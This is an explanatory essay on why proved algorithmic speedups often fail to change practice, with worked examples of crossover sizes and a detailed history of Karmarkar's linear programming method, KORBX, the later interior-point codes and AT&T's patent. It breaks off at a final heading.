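# Celebrated algorithmic breakthroughs and their gradual effect on practice

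## How is the speed of an algorithm measured?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list or finding the quickest route across a road network. A program is one way of writing that procedure for a machine to run. Computer scientists judge algorithms mostly by what they can prove about them, and programs mostly by timing them. Over the past half century, they hailed several algorithms as revolutionary because of such proofs, but everyday computing then changed slowly, indirectly or not at all. These cases are puzzling because mathematicians can prove that an algorithm is faster than every rival, yet it can still run slower than those rivals on every input that anyone has.

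To find the shortest paths from one point in a network to all the others, programmers have long used an algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. In 2025 Duan and colleagues published the first deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) with a better proved running time on sparse networks, where each point has only a few links. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, wrote the new method in C++ and compared it with Dijkstra's on random networks, grids and United States road maps. Dijkstra's was three to four times faster in every setting. On the largest random networks, with about 34 million points, the new method took 84 seconds and Dijkstra's took 22. They estimated that the new method would be faster only on networks with vastly more than 10^67 points, while the Earth contains about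 10^50 atoms. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the proof doesn't measure running time in seconds.

### Counting steps

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's speed by counting steps rather than seconds. *Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* (McGeoch, 2001) uses the simplest model for its tutorial, in which every basic operation, such as adding two numbers, comparing them or copying one, counts as one step. Its example is finding a number of a given rank, such as the median, among n numbers. The algorithm picks one number, compares it with all the others, puts the smaller ones on its left and the larger ones on its right, and repeats the process on whichever side holds the answer. The first round takes n − 1 comparisons. In the worst case, each round eliminates only the number just picked, so the total is (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2, or 499,500 comparisons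 for a thousand numbers.

The letter n stands for the size of the input, which for problems about whole numbers means the number of digits, not the number itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates this with trial division, which factors a number x by trying every smaller number as a divisor. The work grows in proportion to x, so each extra binary digit doubles it, and a number with only 60 binary digits can be larger than the age of the universe in seconds. By contrast, Euclid's ancient method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, or about 2,000 divisions for a pair of 400-digit numbers.

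Exact step counts are tedious, so theorists usually keep only the part that matters for large n and write it in O-notation. A running time f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are positive constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of a sorting routine that takes 0.5(n^2 + n) steps. The lone n hardly matters for large n, and the 0.5 is a fixed multiplier, so both are dropped to give O(n^2). This growth rate is the algorithm's asymptotic running time.

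The definition allows an algorithm to be faster in theory without being faster in practice, for two reasons. The constant factor c may be any size, and the inequality need not hold for inputs smaller than n₀, which may be larger than any input in existence.

There are decent reasons to drop the constant, which depends on the machine, the programming language and the programmer's skill, and can vary even when these are fixed. McGeoch notes that the time to fetch one value from memory can vary by a factor of a million, depending on where in the machine the value is stored. Cohen and Woodard, writing for Red Hat in 2019, compare stepping through an array, whose items lie side by side in memory, with stepping through a linked list, whose items are scattered. Both tasks are O(n), but the list is much slower. However, part of the constant comes from the algorithm itself. The method of Duan and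 colleagues splits the network recursively, maintains a special data structure at each level and makes repeated sweeps to reduce the set of starting points, all of which adds to c.

### Polynomial time

The coarsest distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth. A polynomial-time algorithm has a running time bounded by a fixed power of the input length n, such as n^2 or n^3, while an exponential-time algorithm has a running time that grows like 2^n. At n = 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. Edmonds (1965), in *Paths, Trees, and Flowers*, proposed polynomial growth (he said "algebraic") as the mark of a "good" algorithm, and it became the usual theoretical standard of efficiency. The standard is convenient because most changes in how one models the computer don't affect which algorithms meet it, and because a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another one as a subroutine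 still runs in polynomial time.

Edmonds qualified the criterion in ways that later readers sometimes forgot. He called it rough in practice, since nobody will ever face a problem above some bounded size, and he wrote that the computational details are vital for practical purposes. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the standard objection that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps is exponential and one taking n^10000 steps is polynomial, yet everyone would prefer the exponential one. The polynomial algorithm already needs 2^10000 steps at n = 2, and it becomes faster than the exponential one only when n exceeds about 3 × 10^13. Aaronson replies on empirical grounds that such algorithms rarely turn up, and that polynomial time has coincided with "efficient in practice" so often that theorists became comfortable treating the two as the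 same. He considers it an open question why they coincide so often.

### Worst case and typical case

Inputs of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty, so the usual convention is to quote the worst case, the longest the algorithm can take on any input of a given size. McGeoch's median-finding method has a worst case of O(n^2), but its average is only O(n) if every number is equally likely to be picked. For a thousand numbers, that means a few thousand comparisons instead of half a million. A variant taught in introductory courses picks its numbers by an elaborate rule and guarantees O(n) even in the worst case, but McGeoch reports that people generally consider it too complicated and computationally demanding to be useful.

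Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, explains why worst-case analysis remains the convention. A good worst-case guarantee holds for every input, so it suits general-purpose code such as a programming language's default sorting routine. Average-case analysis requires someone to say which inputs are likely, and often nobody knows.

His most famous example of the convention going wrong is linear programming, the problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the 1940s, routinely solves linear programs with millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed artificial linear programs on which it takes exponentially many steps. The ellipsoid method, the first with a polynomial worst case, cannot compete with it in practice. Anyone choosing by worst case alone would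 pick the wrong method. (Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, narrows this gap between theory and experience by measuring running times on slightly perturbed inputs.)

### The crossover size

Critics of complexity theory sometimes say that a statement about growth as n goes to infinity implies nothing about the n that people care about. Aaronson accepts the logic, but argues that someone who rejects an asymptotic conclusion should say what they are betting on instead, for instance that the constant factors are enormous. For two competing algorithms, the bet is about the crossover size, above which the asymptotically better one is faster.

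Suppose the old method costs a·n^p steps and the new one b·n^q, with q smaller than p and b larger than a. The new method is faster when

b·n^q < a·n^p.

Dividing both sides by a·n^q gives n^(p−q) > b/a, and therefore

n > (b/a)^(1/(p−q)).

If two algorithms take an^p and bn^q steps, with p > q and b > a, the second is faster once n exceeds (b/a)^(1/(p − q)). This threshold grows with the ratio of the constants, but a small gap between the exponents can raise it far more, because the gap is in the denominator of the power.

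If a new method lowers the exponent from 3 to 2 but has ten times the old method's constant, the two take the same number of steps at n = 10. At n = 1,000, the new method takes a hundredth as many steps as the old one, so the old method would be worth keeping only for very small problems.

If the same tenfold increase in the constant comes with a reduction in the exponent from 3 to 2.9, the crossover is at n = 10^(1/0.1) = 10^10. At n = 1,000 the new method is still five times slower. At the crossover both methods need about 10^30 steps (with a = 1), which would take some 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second, so the new method is faster only on problems too large for either to finish. The crossover is also more sensitive to errors in the constant. If the true ratio is 20 rather than 10, the crossover doubles in the first example but increases about a thousandfold in this one.

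The formula closely estimates the crossover between two methods of multiplying n × n tables of numbers. The textbook method takes 2n^3 − n^2 operations, while Volker Strassen's method of 1968 takes fewer than 7n^2.808 − 6n^2. Using only the leading terms, with the exact exponent log₂ 7, the formula gives a crossover near n = 667. McGeoch gives 654, and the smaller terms account for the difference. Both figures are based on operation counts, so the crossover in running time may differ.

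Some improvements are smaller than even a slight reduction in the exponent of n. On sparse networks, Dijkstra's algorithm takes on the order of n log n steps, and the 2025 method takes on the order of n (log n)^(2/3). Castro and colleagues calculate the crossover in the same way and find that the new method is faster only when log₂ n exceeds the cube of the ratio of the constants. The table compares this result with the two worked examples.

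| Ratio of constants | Crossover, n^3 against n^2 | Crossover, n^3 against n^2.9 | Crossover, n log n against n (log n)^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 | 256 |
| 3 | 3 | about 59,000 | about 1.3 × 10^8 |
| 5 | 5 | about 9.8 million | about 4 × 10^37 |
| 10 | 10 | 10^10 | about 10^301 |

(For a ratio of three, Castro and colleagues print 10^9 in the last column, but their formula gives 2^27, the figure above.) In their best result on random networks, at 2^17 points, the new method was 2.8 times slower. Putting that into the formula gives a ratio of about 7 and a crossover around 10^112 points. The exponent is only a rough guide because the formula ignores smaller terms, but no plausible correction would bring the crossover down to the size of a road map.

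Sherry and Thompson reconstructed step counts for the earliest and latest algorithms in 65 per cent of the problem families they studied and found almost no systematic increase in the constants. This suggests that better bounds do not usually come with prohibitively large constants, though they add that the algorithms whose steps are hardest to count may also have the worst ones.

### Three kinds of improvement

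People who call an algorithm "faster" may mean any of three things, and much of the disappointment with celebrated theorems comes from confusing them.

People who call an algorithm faster may mean that it has a better proved bound. Such a bound describes how the running time grows with the size of the input, usually in the worst case, and can be proved without running the algorithm. An extreme example is what Lipton (2010), in *Galactic Algorithms*, calls a galactic algorithm, which has an excellent asymptotic running time but is never used to compute anything. A bound can still be worth having when the algorithm is impractical. Boaz Barak argues on the blog Windows on Theory that a clumsy polynomial-time algorithm for a problem proves that exhaustive search is not the best possible method, and that further improvements often follow.

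A faster algorithm may mean a program that runs faster on real inputs. This is measured by timing the program and doesn't require a new theorem. For the median problem, Castro and colleagues used a newer routine that has the same O(n) guarantee as the elaborate textbook variant but ran about ten times as fast in benchmarks they cite. McGeoch cites a report from Jon Bentley that simple changes to how a program uses memory can make it up to 16 times faster. Gains like these, which come from better methods and better code on the same hardware, are algorithmic speed-ups.

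Or they may mean that a new class of problems has become practical to solve. Sherry and Thompson give the example of arranging items in a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible on average. The naive method takes exponential time, and exponential-time methods are often too slow to use by n = 100. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a polynomial-time method, and in the same year Hu and Tucker published one that takes on the order of n log n steps for a narrower version, in which all the items are at the tips of the tree.

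How much a speed-up increases the size of input a program can handle depends on how its running time grows with the input size n. If the running time grows as n^3, a program made a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as large in the same time. If it grows as 2^n, the same thousandfold speed-up adds only about ten to n.

A capability jump is a sudden, large increase in the problems that people can solve in practice, well above the earlier trend. Suppose the running times of programs for some problem have halved every two years. After a decade, the programs are 32 times faster, but the change is still gradual. A single release that made them a thousand times faster would deliver twenty years of progress at once. This would be a capability jump if users could then solve problems they had previously abandoned, but not if all their problems already ran in under a second. The definition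 sets no exact threshold, so some cases will be borderline, but a new theorem that has no effect on what anyone can solve is not a capability jump.

Anyone asking whether technologies, including AI, advance in leaps has to choose which of these records to use. Sherry and Thompson observe that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms, judged by their proved bounds, improved in large and infrequent steps. A history based on theorems will therefore contain many leaps, whether or not users noticed any. It will also miss advances such as neural networks, the trainable systems behind most current AI, which came to work well even though, as Roughgarden points out, researchers had once dismissed the kind of optimisation problem involved in training them as intractable.

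## Did Karmarkar's method beat the simplex method when it appeared?

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published an algorithm for linear programming and proved that it runs in polynomial time, which nobody had proved for the simplex method. He also claimed that it was about fifty times faster than simplex on large problems. His proof was correct, but the claim about speed took a decade to resolve, partly because Karmarkar would not release his test problems, and partly because the methods that eventually competed with simplex differed from the one in his proof.

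### The simplex method

For a small linear program, suppose a bakery makes x trays of bread and y trays of cake a day. Every tray uses one sack of flour, and there are five sacks. A tray of bread takes one hour of oven time and a tray of cake takes three, and there are nine hours. Bread earns 2 a tray and cake earns 3. The bakery's problem is to

maximise 2x + 3y

subject to x + y ≤ 5, x + 3y ≤ 9, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

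The plans that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible region, here a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 3). Because the profit is linear, at least one corner gives the highest profit in the region. The simplex method therefore moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the profit.

The simplex method starts at (0, 0), where the profit is zero. Dantzig's original rule increases the variable that earns most per unit, which is y. The oven time runs out at y = 3, so the first step leads to (0, 3) and a profit of 9. We write s for the unused flour and t for the unused oven time. In terms of x and t, the profit is 9 + x − t, so increasing x still raises it. The flour runs out at x = 3, so the second step leads to (3, 2) and a profit of 12. In terms of s and t, the profit is 12 − 1.5s − 0.5t. Neither s nor t can be negative, so no plan earns more than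 12 and the method stops.

The numbers 1.5 and 0.5 are the most the bakery should pay for another sack of flour and another hour of oven time. They also solve a second linear program, called the dual, which finds the lowest total value of the flour and oven time at prices that cover the profit on every tray. Here that total is 5 × 1.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 12, equal to the best profit. The two totals are always equal at the optimum, and later methods used the gap between them to measure how far a solution was from optimal.

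Dantzig designed the simplex method in 1947. Bixby (2012) reports in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that its first non-trivial application, a diet problem with 21 constraints and 77 variables, took 120 person-days. By the early 1980s, oil companies and airlines were using simplex codes on problems with thousands of variables.

A small change to the numbers can make the simplex method take a long route. To maximise 10x + y subject to x ≤ 1 and 20x + y ≤ 100, with neither variable negative, the best corner is (0, 100), one step from the origin. But a unit of x adds ten times as much to the total as a unit of y, so Dantzig's rule increases x first and goes to (1, 0), then (1, 80), then (0, 100), visiting all four corners. The same happens in Klee and Minty's artificial problems of 1972, which can have any number of variables. With n variables, the feasible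 region is a deformed n-dimensional cube with 2n constraints and 2^n corners, and Dantzig's rule visits every corner. At n = 50, that is about 10^15 corners from only 100 constraints, which would take some 36 years at a million steps a second.

Schrijver notes in *The New Linear Programming Method of Karmarkar*, written soon after the announcement, that nobody had proved a polynomial bound for the simplex method under any other rule for choosing the next corner. Users had little reason to mind, since the inputs that made the method slow almost never turned up in their work.

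### The first polynomial-time algorithm

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan obtained the first polynomial bound for linear programming in 1979 by adapting the ellipsoid method, which Naum Shor had developed for nonlinear problems. The method looks for a point that satisfies a list of inequalities. This is enough to solve a linear program, because the list can combine the constraints of the program and its dual with the requirement that their objective values be equal.

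The ellipsoid method starts with a ball that contains the whole feasible region and checks whether its centre satisfies every inequality. If the centre violates one, a cut through the centre removes half of the ball without removing any solutions. The method then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and tests the new centre. Schrijver proves that with n variables each ellipsoid has less than e^(−1/(4n)) times the volume of the one before. If the feasible region's volume is above some known minimum, one of the centres must land in the region before the ellipsoids shrink below that minimum.

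The shrinkage is guaranteed but slow. With 1,000 variables, 4,000 steps guarantee a reduction only by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and the starting ball can be vastly larger than the region inside it. Describing the ellipsoids also requires enormous precision. Schrijver gives the slow shrinkage and the need for precision as two of the reasons for the method's poor performance.

Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, recalls a "wildly misinformed" New York Times article which claimed that Khachiyan had solved the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities and has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Researchers tried many times to turn the ellipsoid method into a usable linear programming code, but found it extremely inefficient and soon gave up. When Karmarkar announced his result five years later, they had already seen one front-page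 breakthrough in linear programming fail in practice.

### One step of Karmarkar's method

Karmarkar's algorithm is an interior-point method, meaning that it moves through the inside of the feasible region. Always moving in the direction that lowers the objective function fastest works badly near the region's boundary, because that direction may run into the boundary after a tiny improvement. Karmarkar's algorithm therefore changes the coordinates before each step so that the current point is at the centre, with room to move in every direction.

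Karmarkar wrote the linear program in a special form: minimise c·x subject to Ax = 0, where the variables are non-negative and add up to 1, and the minimum of c·x is zero. Schrijver shows how to convert any linear program into a closely related form. A small example of Karmarkar's form has three variables, no Ax = 0 constraints, and the objective x₂ + 2x₃. The feasible region is a triangle, and the minimum is at the corner (1, 0, 0). Suppose the current point is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), where the objective is 2/3.

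1. Rescale. Divide each coordinate by its current value, then divide the results by their sum. The current point moves to the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Multiply each cost coefficient by the current value of its variable to match, which turns (0, 1, 2) into (0, 1/3, 1/3).
2. Move. The direction of descent is the negative of the new cost, but following it directly would break the rule that the coordinates add up to 1. Project it onto the directions that keep the rule, which here means subtracting the average. This gives (2/9, −1/9, −1/9). Go along it for half the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).
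3. Map back. Multiply each coordinate by its old value and divide by the sum. The new point is (2/3, 2/9, 1/9), and it costs 4/9.

The step reduces the objective value by a third. Without the rescaling, the projected direction would have been (1, 0, −1), which heads towards x₃ = 0, the nearest boundary. Gleick (1984), reporting on the discovery for the New York Times, quotes Karmarkar as saying that without the warping the direction that seems best "is an illusion".

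With the constraints Ax = 0 restored, the projection takes more work. Let D be the matrix with the current point on its diagonal, and let B be the matrix AD with a row of ones added underneath. The direction is then

−[I − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹B]Dc,

and computing it means solving a system of linear equations at every step. A simplex step is far cheaper. Interior-point methods can compete only if they take far fewer steps.

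To prove that the steps add up, Karmarkar needed a measure of progress that takes account of the walls as well as the cost. In Schrijver's version this is

(c·x)^n / (x₁x₂…xₙ).

The numerator falls as the cost falls, but if the point moves towards a wall, a coordinate shrinks and the ratio goes up again. Schrijver proves that every step multiplies the ratio by less than 2/e, about 0.74. In the example, the ratio goes from 10.67 to 5.33, a larger drop than the proof guarantees. The product of the coordinates cannot exceed a fixed limit, so if the ratio keeps falling, the cost must eventually fall too. Once the cost is small enough, a nearby corner must be an exact solution.

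Schrijver's count of the work in Karmarkar's method can be compared with his count for the ellipsoid method. All the entries omit constant factors, and T is the largest number in the input.

| | Ellipsoid method | Karmarkar's method |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | n^3 log T | n^2 log T |
| Arithmetic operations per step | n^2 | n^3 |
| Digits of precision | n^3 log T | n^2 log T |
| Total bit operations | n^8 (log T)^2 | n^7 (log T)^2 |

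On this count Karmarkar gained a factor of n, and Shanno's bounds, in different units, also differ by a factor of n. That is a substantial theoretical improvement, but it doesn't explain why programmers abandoned the ellipsoid method within a few years and are still developing interior-point methods. A more important difference is how much better each method can perform than its proof guarantees. According to Gleick, the ellipsoid method's average performance was not much better than its worst case. An interior-point program can take much longer steps than the proof allows for, going most of the way to the nearest wall each time, usually without trouble.

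### The connection with barrier methods

Karmarkar's rescaling looked new. The idea of staying away from the walls was much older, and earlier researchers had carried it out by changing the cost instead of the coordinates. To minimise c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, they minimised

c·x − μ(ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln xₙ)

subject to Ax = b alone, where μ is a positive number. As any variable approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the expression being minimised shoots up. The logarithms act as a barrier along every wall. Shanno compares them to the invisible fences that give a dog a stronger shock the closer it gets to the edge of the garden.

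The simplest case is to minimise x subject to x ≥ 0, which has the solution x = 0. With the barrier, we minimise x − μ ln x instead. Its derivative, 1 − μ/x, is zero at x = μ, so as μ shrinks towards zero the answer approaches the true solution from inside the feasible region. Ragnar Frisch suggested the logarithmic barrier in an unpublished manuscript of 1955. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed the theory in a 1968 book, where they proved that the solutions converge as μ goes to zero for a much wider class of problems than linear programs.

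For a given μ, the method takes a step by approximating the expression with a quadratic and moving towards the minimum of that, which is Newton's method. With X for the matrix that has the current point on its diagonal, e for a column of ones and P for a projection that preserves the constraints, one can write the step in Shanno's account as

XP(e − Xc/μ).

Like Karmarkar's step, this involves rescaling by the current point, projecting and rescaling back. Philip Gill, Walter Murray, Michael Saunders, John Tomlin and Margaret Wright showed that, with the right choice of μ, Karmarkar's method is a special case of the barrier method. Wright presented the result in 1985, and the group published it in 1986.

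The three-variable example bears this out. At (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), setting μ to 1/6 gives a barrier step of (1/2, −1/3, −1/6). Karmarkar's step from the same point was (1/6, −1/9, −1/18), exactly a third as long in the same direction. (The full barrier step would land on the corner (1, 0, 0), which is the solution but also on the boundary, so a program would stop short of it.)

Gill and colleagues' result freed researchers to shrink μ in many different ways, and Shanno describes a flood of papers that proved polynomial bounds for these variants without Karmarkar's projective change of coordinates. Programmers were already simplifying the method in another way, known as affine scaling. It divides each variable by its current value, as Karmarkar did, but leaves out the second division by the sum. Several groups proposed it in the mid-1980s and later discovered that the Soviet mathematician I. I.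 Dikin had published it in 1967. Affine scaling is easier to program, but according to Shanno nobody has proved a bound for it as strong as the one that made Karmarkar's method famous.

### Was it fifty times faster?

Karmarkar presented his algorithm in April 1984 at the Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to Schrijver, Karmarkar claimed there that it ran about 50 times faster than simplex on the largest problems tested. The paper appeared that December without computational details.

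By then the story was in the newspapers. In November, Gleick called the discovery a "startling theoretical breakthrough" and described inquiries from brokerage houses, oil companies and airlines. American Airlines had begun working with Karmarkar on problems such as crew scheduling and where each plane should refuel, and Exxon was studying the method for dividing crude oil among refineries. Gleick wrote that the method existed only as rough code and that nobody could judge its full value until it had been tested on a wide range of problems. Dantzig, then a professor at Stanford, told him that "the results are not all in yet". But Gleick also reported that people who had tried early versions at Bell Labs found them many times faster than simplex, especially on harder problems.

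Karmarkar made the claim again in August 1985, in a plenary lecture to the International Symposium on Mathematical Programming at MIT. Shanno remembers him claiming to be 50 or 100 times as fast as the best simplex codes, and remembers the audience as sceptical and quite annoyed. Karmarkar offered a few comparisons but refused to fully disclose his test problems, programs and running times. Martin Beale, a pioneer of commercial linear programming, told the Boston Globe, "I habitually mistrust all secret mathematics." The newspaper's report, which Schrijver quotes at length, also said that other researchers could not replicate the results.

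Karmarkar argued in the lecture that mathematicians agree on what makes a proof convincing but have no similar agreement about computational experiments. Many listeners disputed this there, and Schrijver sides with them. He writes that the accepted practice was to provide the program, the data, the type of computer, the output and the running time, so that others could repeat the test. He accepts that Bell Labs may have had respectable reasons for keeping an unfinished product private, but he objects that Karmarkar was not similarly reserved in his claims.

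The sceptics had a good case, because a ratio of running times depends on the problems chosen, the quality of the rival code and the machine each program runs on, and outsiders knew none of these. In 1986, John Hooker's tutorial *Karmarkar's Linear Programming Algorithm* described the method in enough detail for outsiders to at least write their own programs and test it themselves. It also reviewed recent attempts to make the method perform as promised.

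### KORBX and its test results

AT&T published detailed results in 1989, when it was selling KORBX, a set of interior-point programs on a computer with eight processors and 256 megabytes of memory. Shanno puts its price at several million dollars. *The AT&T KORBX® System* (Cheng, Houck and colleagues, 1989) describes the machine and reports its times on 33 problems, most of them from Netlib, a public collection of test problems.

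For comparison, they ran MINOS, a simplex code from Stanford, on one of the KORBX machine's processors, and the interior-point program on one processor and on all eight. MINOS solved 31 of the 33 problems. The ratios of running times for those 31 problems follow.

| | Interior-point code on one processor | Interior-point code on eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up over MINOS | 3.4 | 8.1 |
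| Smallest speed-up | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Largest speed-up | 136 | 348 |
| Problems with a speed-up above 50 | 2 of 31 | 6 of 31 |

The single-processor column is the fairer test of the algorithm, and the typical speedup there was between three and four times. On one small problem MINOS was slightly faster. The largest single-processor speedup on a Netlib problem was 33 times, and Cheng and colleagues had changed the program's default settings for that problem. The two problems with speedups above 50 times came from other sources, and one of them was randomly generated.

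Even these figures probably overstate the interior-point method's relative performance. Cheng and colleagues had written some of its critical routines in assembly language to suit the machine's memory and vector hardware, while MINOS ran as ordinary Fortran and gained little from that hardware. MINOS was also mainly a code for nonlinear problems, though Bixby considers its simplex routine very good.

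However, Karmarkar's original claim was about large problems, and the gains increased with size. On a problem with about 400 constraints and 2,100 variables, both programs took less than half a minute on one processor. On one with about 2,000 constraints and 19,000 variables, MINOS took nearly eight hours and the interior-point program took less than three and a half minutes. The claim of a fiftyfold speedup was therefore not absurd for someone with problems like the second, but as a general statement about the best simplex codes, it was wrong by a wide margin on AT&T's own figures.

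Results on the customers' problems were similar. The customers supplied most of the comparison times, running commercial simplex codes on an IBM 3090 mainframe.

| Problem | Simplex time | KORBX time |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and training plan for army lieutenants | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The same for lieutenant colonels | 47 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Pacific cables and satellite circuits, ten-year plan | 76 minutes | 18 minutes |
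| Airline planning | 500 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Bond trading | unsolved after 120 minutes | 12 minutes |

The airline row shows how much the comparison depended on the way people used simplex. The airline had its own method of finding a good starting solution, which cut the simplex time by at least a factor of six. This reduced KORBX's speed advantage from a factor of about 22 to less than four. The tests also used an IBM simplex code for which IBM had already released a replacement. Bixby writes that the basic form of simplex codes had hardly changed since the early 1970s.

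The strongest evidence for KORBX came from the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command. Its planners wanted to schedule the evacuation of patients from a war zone to hospitals in the United States while minimising the time each patient spent in the system. The problem grows with the number of days in the plan. A specialised simplex code could solve plans of up to five days, but on the ten-day plan, that code and MINOS both spent thousands of steps without improving the solution. The simplex method can stall like this when many constraints meet at one corner, because it may repeatedly change its description of the corner without leaving it. An interior-point method does not visit corners, so it does not stall in this way. KORBX solved the ten-day plan in 46 minutes and a fifty-day plan, with 79,000 constraints and 267,000 variables, in just over ten hours.

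Outsiders soon tested the machine too. Carolan, Hill and colleagues (1990), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the KORBX® Algorithms for Military Airlift Applications*, ran its four algorithms on models that the command's staff were using. Four of the five researchers worked at the command's headquarters. The fifth, Jeffery Kennington, had written a specialised simplex code for network problems, which AT&T had also compared with KORBX. On three randomly generated network problems in AT&T's tests, the interior-point program on one processor was 4.6 to 6.4 times faster than Kennington's code. On a fourth, the interior-point program finished in three and a half hours, while his code crashed after 28 hours.

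The evaluation also met the demand for openness that Karmarkar had resisted. Netlib distributes the sixteen problems it used, the largest with about 105,000 constraints and 155,000 variables, so anyone could test a rival program on them.

The airlift plans come close to a capability jump, since planners who had been limited to five days could now plan fifty days ahead. But the jump came five years after the theorem, and only for those who could afford the machine. It also did not come directly from the algorithm in the theorem, Karmarkar's projective method. Cheng and colleagues list three basic methods in KORBX, two forms of affine scaling and a primal-dual method, and Shanno writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has ever implemented the projective method successfully.

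### Primal-dual methods and OB1

All these methods spend most of their time solving, at each step, a system of equations built from the matrix AD²Aᵀ, where D is again a diagonal matrix that changes from step to step. In most real problems A is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero, because each variable appears in only a few constraints. The usual procedure, Cholesky factorisation, writes AD²Aᵀ as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose, which makes the equations easy to solve. But the triangular matrix can have many more non-zero entries than the original. On the ten-day airlift plan, A had about 102,000 and the triangular matrix had 1.8 million. Listing the constraints in a better order reduces this growth, so a good ordering can matter as much as a good choice of interior-point method. Fiacco and McCormick had no such tools in the 1960s, when computer memories were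 tiny and people believed that very large systems could only be solved by successive approximation.

The primal-dual method, which came to dominate, works on a linear program and its dual together. It pairs each variable xᵢ with zᵢ, the slack in the matching dual constraint. At the optimum, every product xᵢzᵢ is zero. The barrier replaces these zeros with a positive parameter μ, and the method applies Newton's method to the equations xᵢzᵢ = μ together with the constraints of both programs. As μ shrinks, the values of the two solutions approach the optimal value from opposite sides. When the equations hold exactly, the gap between these values is nμ, where n is the number of variables, so the code can always measure how close it is to the optimum. Early barrier codes had lacked a good rule for shrinking μ, and this gap provided one.

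Irvin Lustig, Roy Marsten and David Shanno built a program called OB1 on this method, starting from an algorithm by Masakazu Kojima and colleagues. The original version needed a feasible starting point, which can be as hard to find as the solution. OB1 used a reformulation in which such a point is easy to find, and so could approach feasibility and optimality at the same time. In autumn 1989 the three presented a comparison of OB1 with the KORBX results that AT&T had finally published. Shanno says only that it "was not favorable to KORBX". He was one of the competitors, but Bixby, who developed the rival CPLEX code, also writes that OB1 and the improved simplex codes together put an end to KORBX. A better choice of algorithm had removed much of the need for the special machine on which AT&T had spent years.

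Sanjay Mehrotra published a further improvement, the predictor-corrector method, in 1992. Each step begins with a trial calculation of a move straight towards the optimum, with μ set to zero. The program checks how far it could go in that direction before hitting a wall and uses the answer to choose μ. If the trial would reduce the average of the products xᵢzᵢ to a tenth of its present value, Mehrotra's rule sets the target at a thousandth of the present value. If the trial would reduce the average only to nine tenths, the target is about 0.73 of the present value, which keeps the next point well away from the walls. A second calculation then finds the actual step and corrects for the error the trial made by treating the equations as linear. Both calculations use the same Cholesky factorisation, so the second adds little computing time.

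This rule worked because it reduced the number of steps on real problems. Nobody designed it to improve a worst-case bound, and there was not yet a full theoretical explanation for its success.

### The patent and the question of priority

When the discovery was announced in 1984, Ronald Graham, the director of mathematical sciences at Bell Labs, told Gleick that an algorithm could not be patented. "A creation of pure thought cannot be protected," he said. In 1988 AT&T announced that it had obtained a patent on Karmarkar's method.

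Shortly after the 1989 comparison, AT&T wrote to Shanno and his partners, who had been giving OB1's source code to researchers for free and selling the program to industry through Marsten's company, XMP Software. AT&T encouraged the research but told them to stop the sales, saying its patent covered all such algorithms. In later discussions, its lawyers claimed that Karmarkar had invented interior-point methods in general. A legal challenge would have been very expensive, so the partners accepted a licence. The arrangement proved unworkable, and they shut the business down.

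They then joined CPLEX and wrote an interior-point code for it, which they called a barrier code because AT&T's patent did not cover that term. As far as Shanno knew, AT&T never tried to enforce the patent again. Solver software still uses the word "barrier".

Shanno thinks that AT&T's broad claim was ridiculous. Fiacco and McCormick's 1968 book has a chapter entitled "Interior Point Algorithms" and won the Lanchester Prize, a leading award in operations research. The book contains a complete theory with convergence proofs and many ideas for computation, and the two wrote a program, SUMT, to go with it. They also noted that the method applied to linear programs. Shanno therefore gives them full credit for the invention, while acknowledging Frisch and others before them. He also argues that the patent covered only the projective method, while AT&T's KORBX relied on affine scaling, which Dikin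 had published two decades earlier.

Shanno had lost a business to this patent, so he is not neutral, but the dates support him. However, the earlier work had been little used in linear programming. Fiacco and McCormick did not pursue the idea because they believed it could not compete with simplex. SUMT ran into difficulties on many applications, which led some people to dismiss interior-point methods. Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, writes that using such methods for linear programming was "unthinkable" while simplex dominated, and that by the early 1980s nearly everyone regarded barrier methods as finished. Richard Karp, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Gleick in 1984 that faith in simplex may have kept people from testing alternatives.

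Karmarkar also proved a bound on the number of steps his method takes, which Fiacco and McCormick had not attempted. They showed that their method converges, but the study of computational complexity was only beginning when they wrote. Even Shanno says that Karmarkar's use of projective transformations was original and that the excitement over his bound was justified. It seems fair to credit Fiacco and McCormick with the method, and Karmarkar with the first proof that a method of this kind solves linear programs in polynomial time. His exaggerated claims about speed gave people a reason to find out whether such methods were also fast in practice.

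### The verdict after ten years

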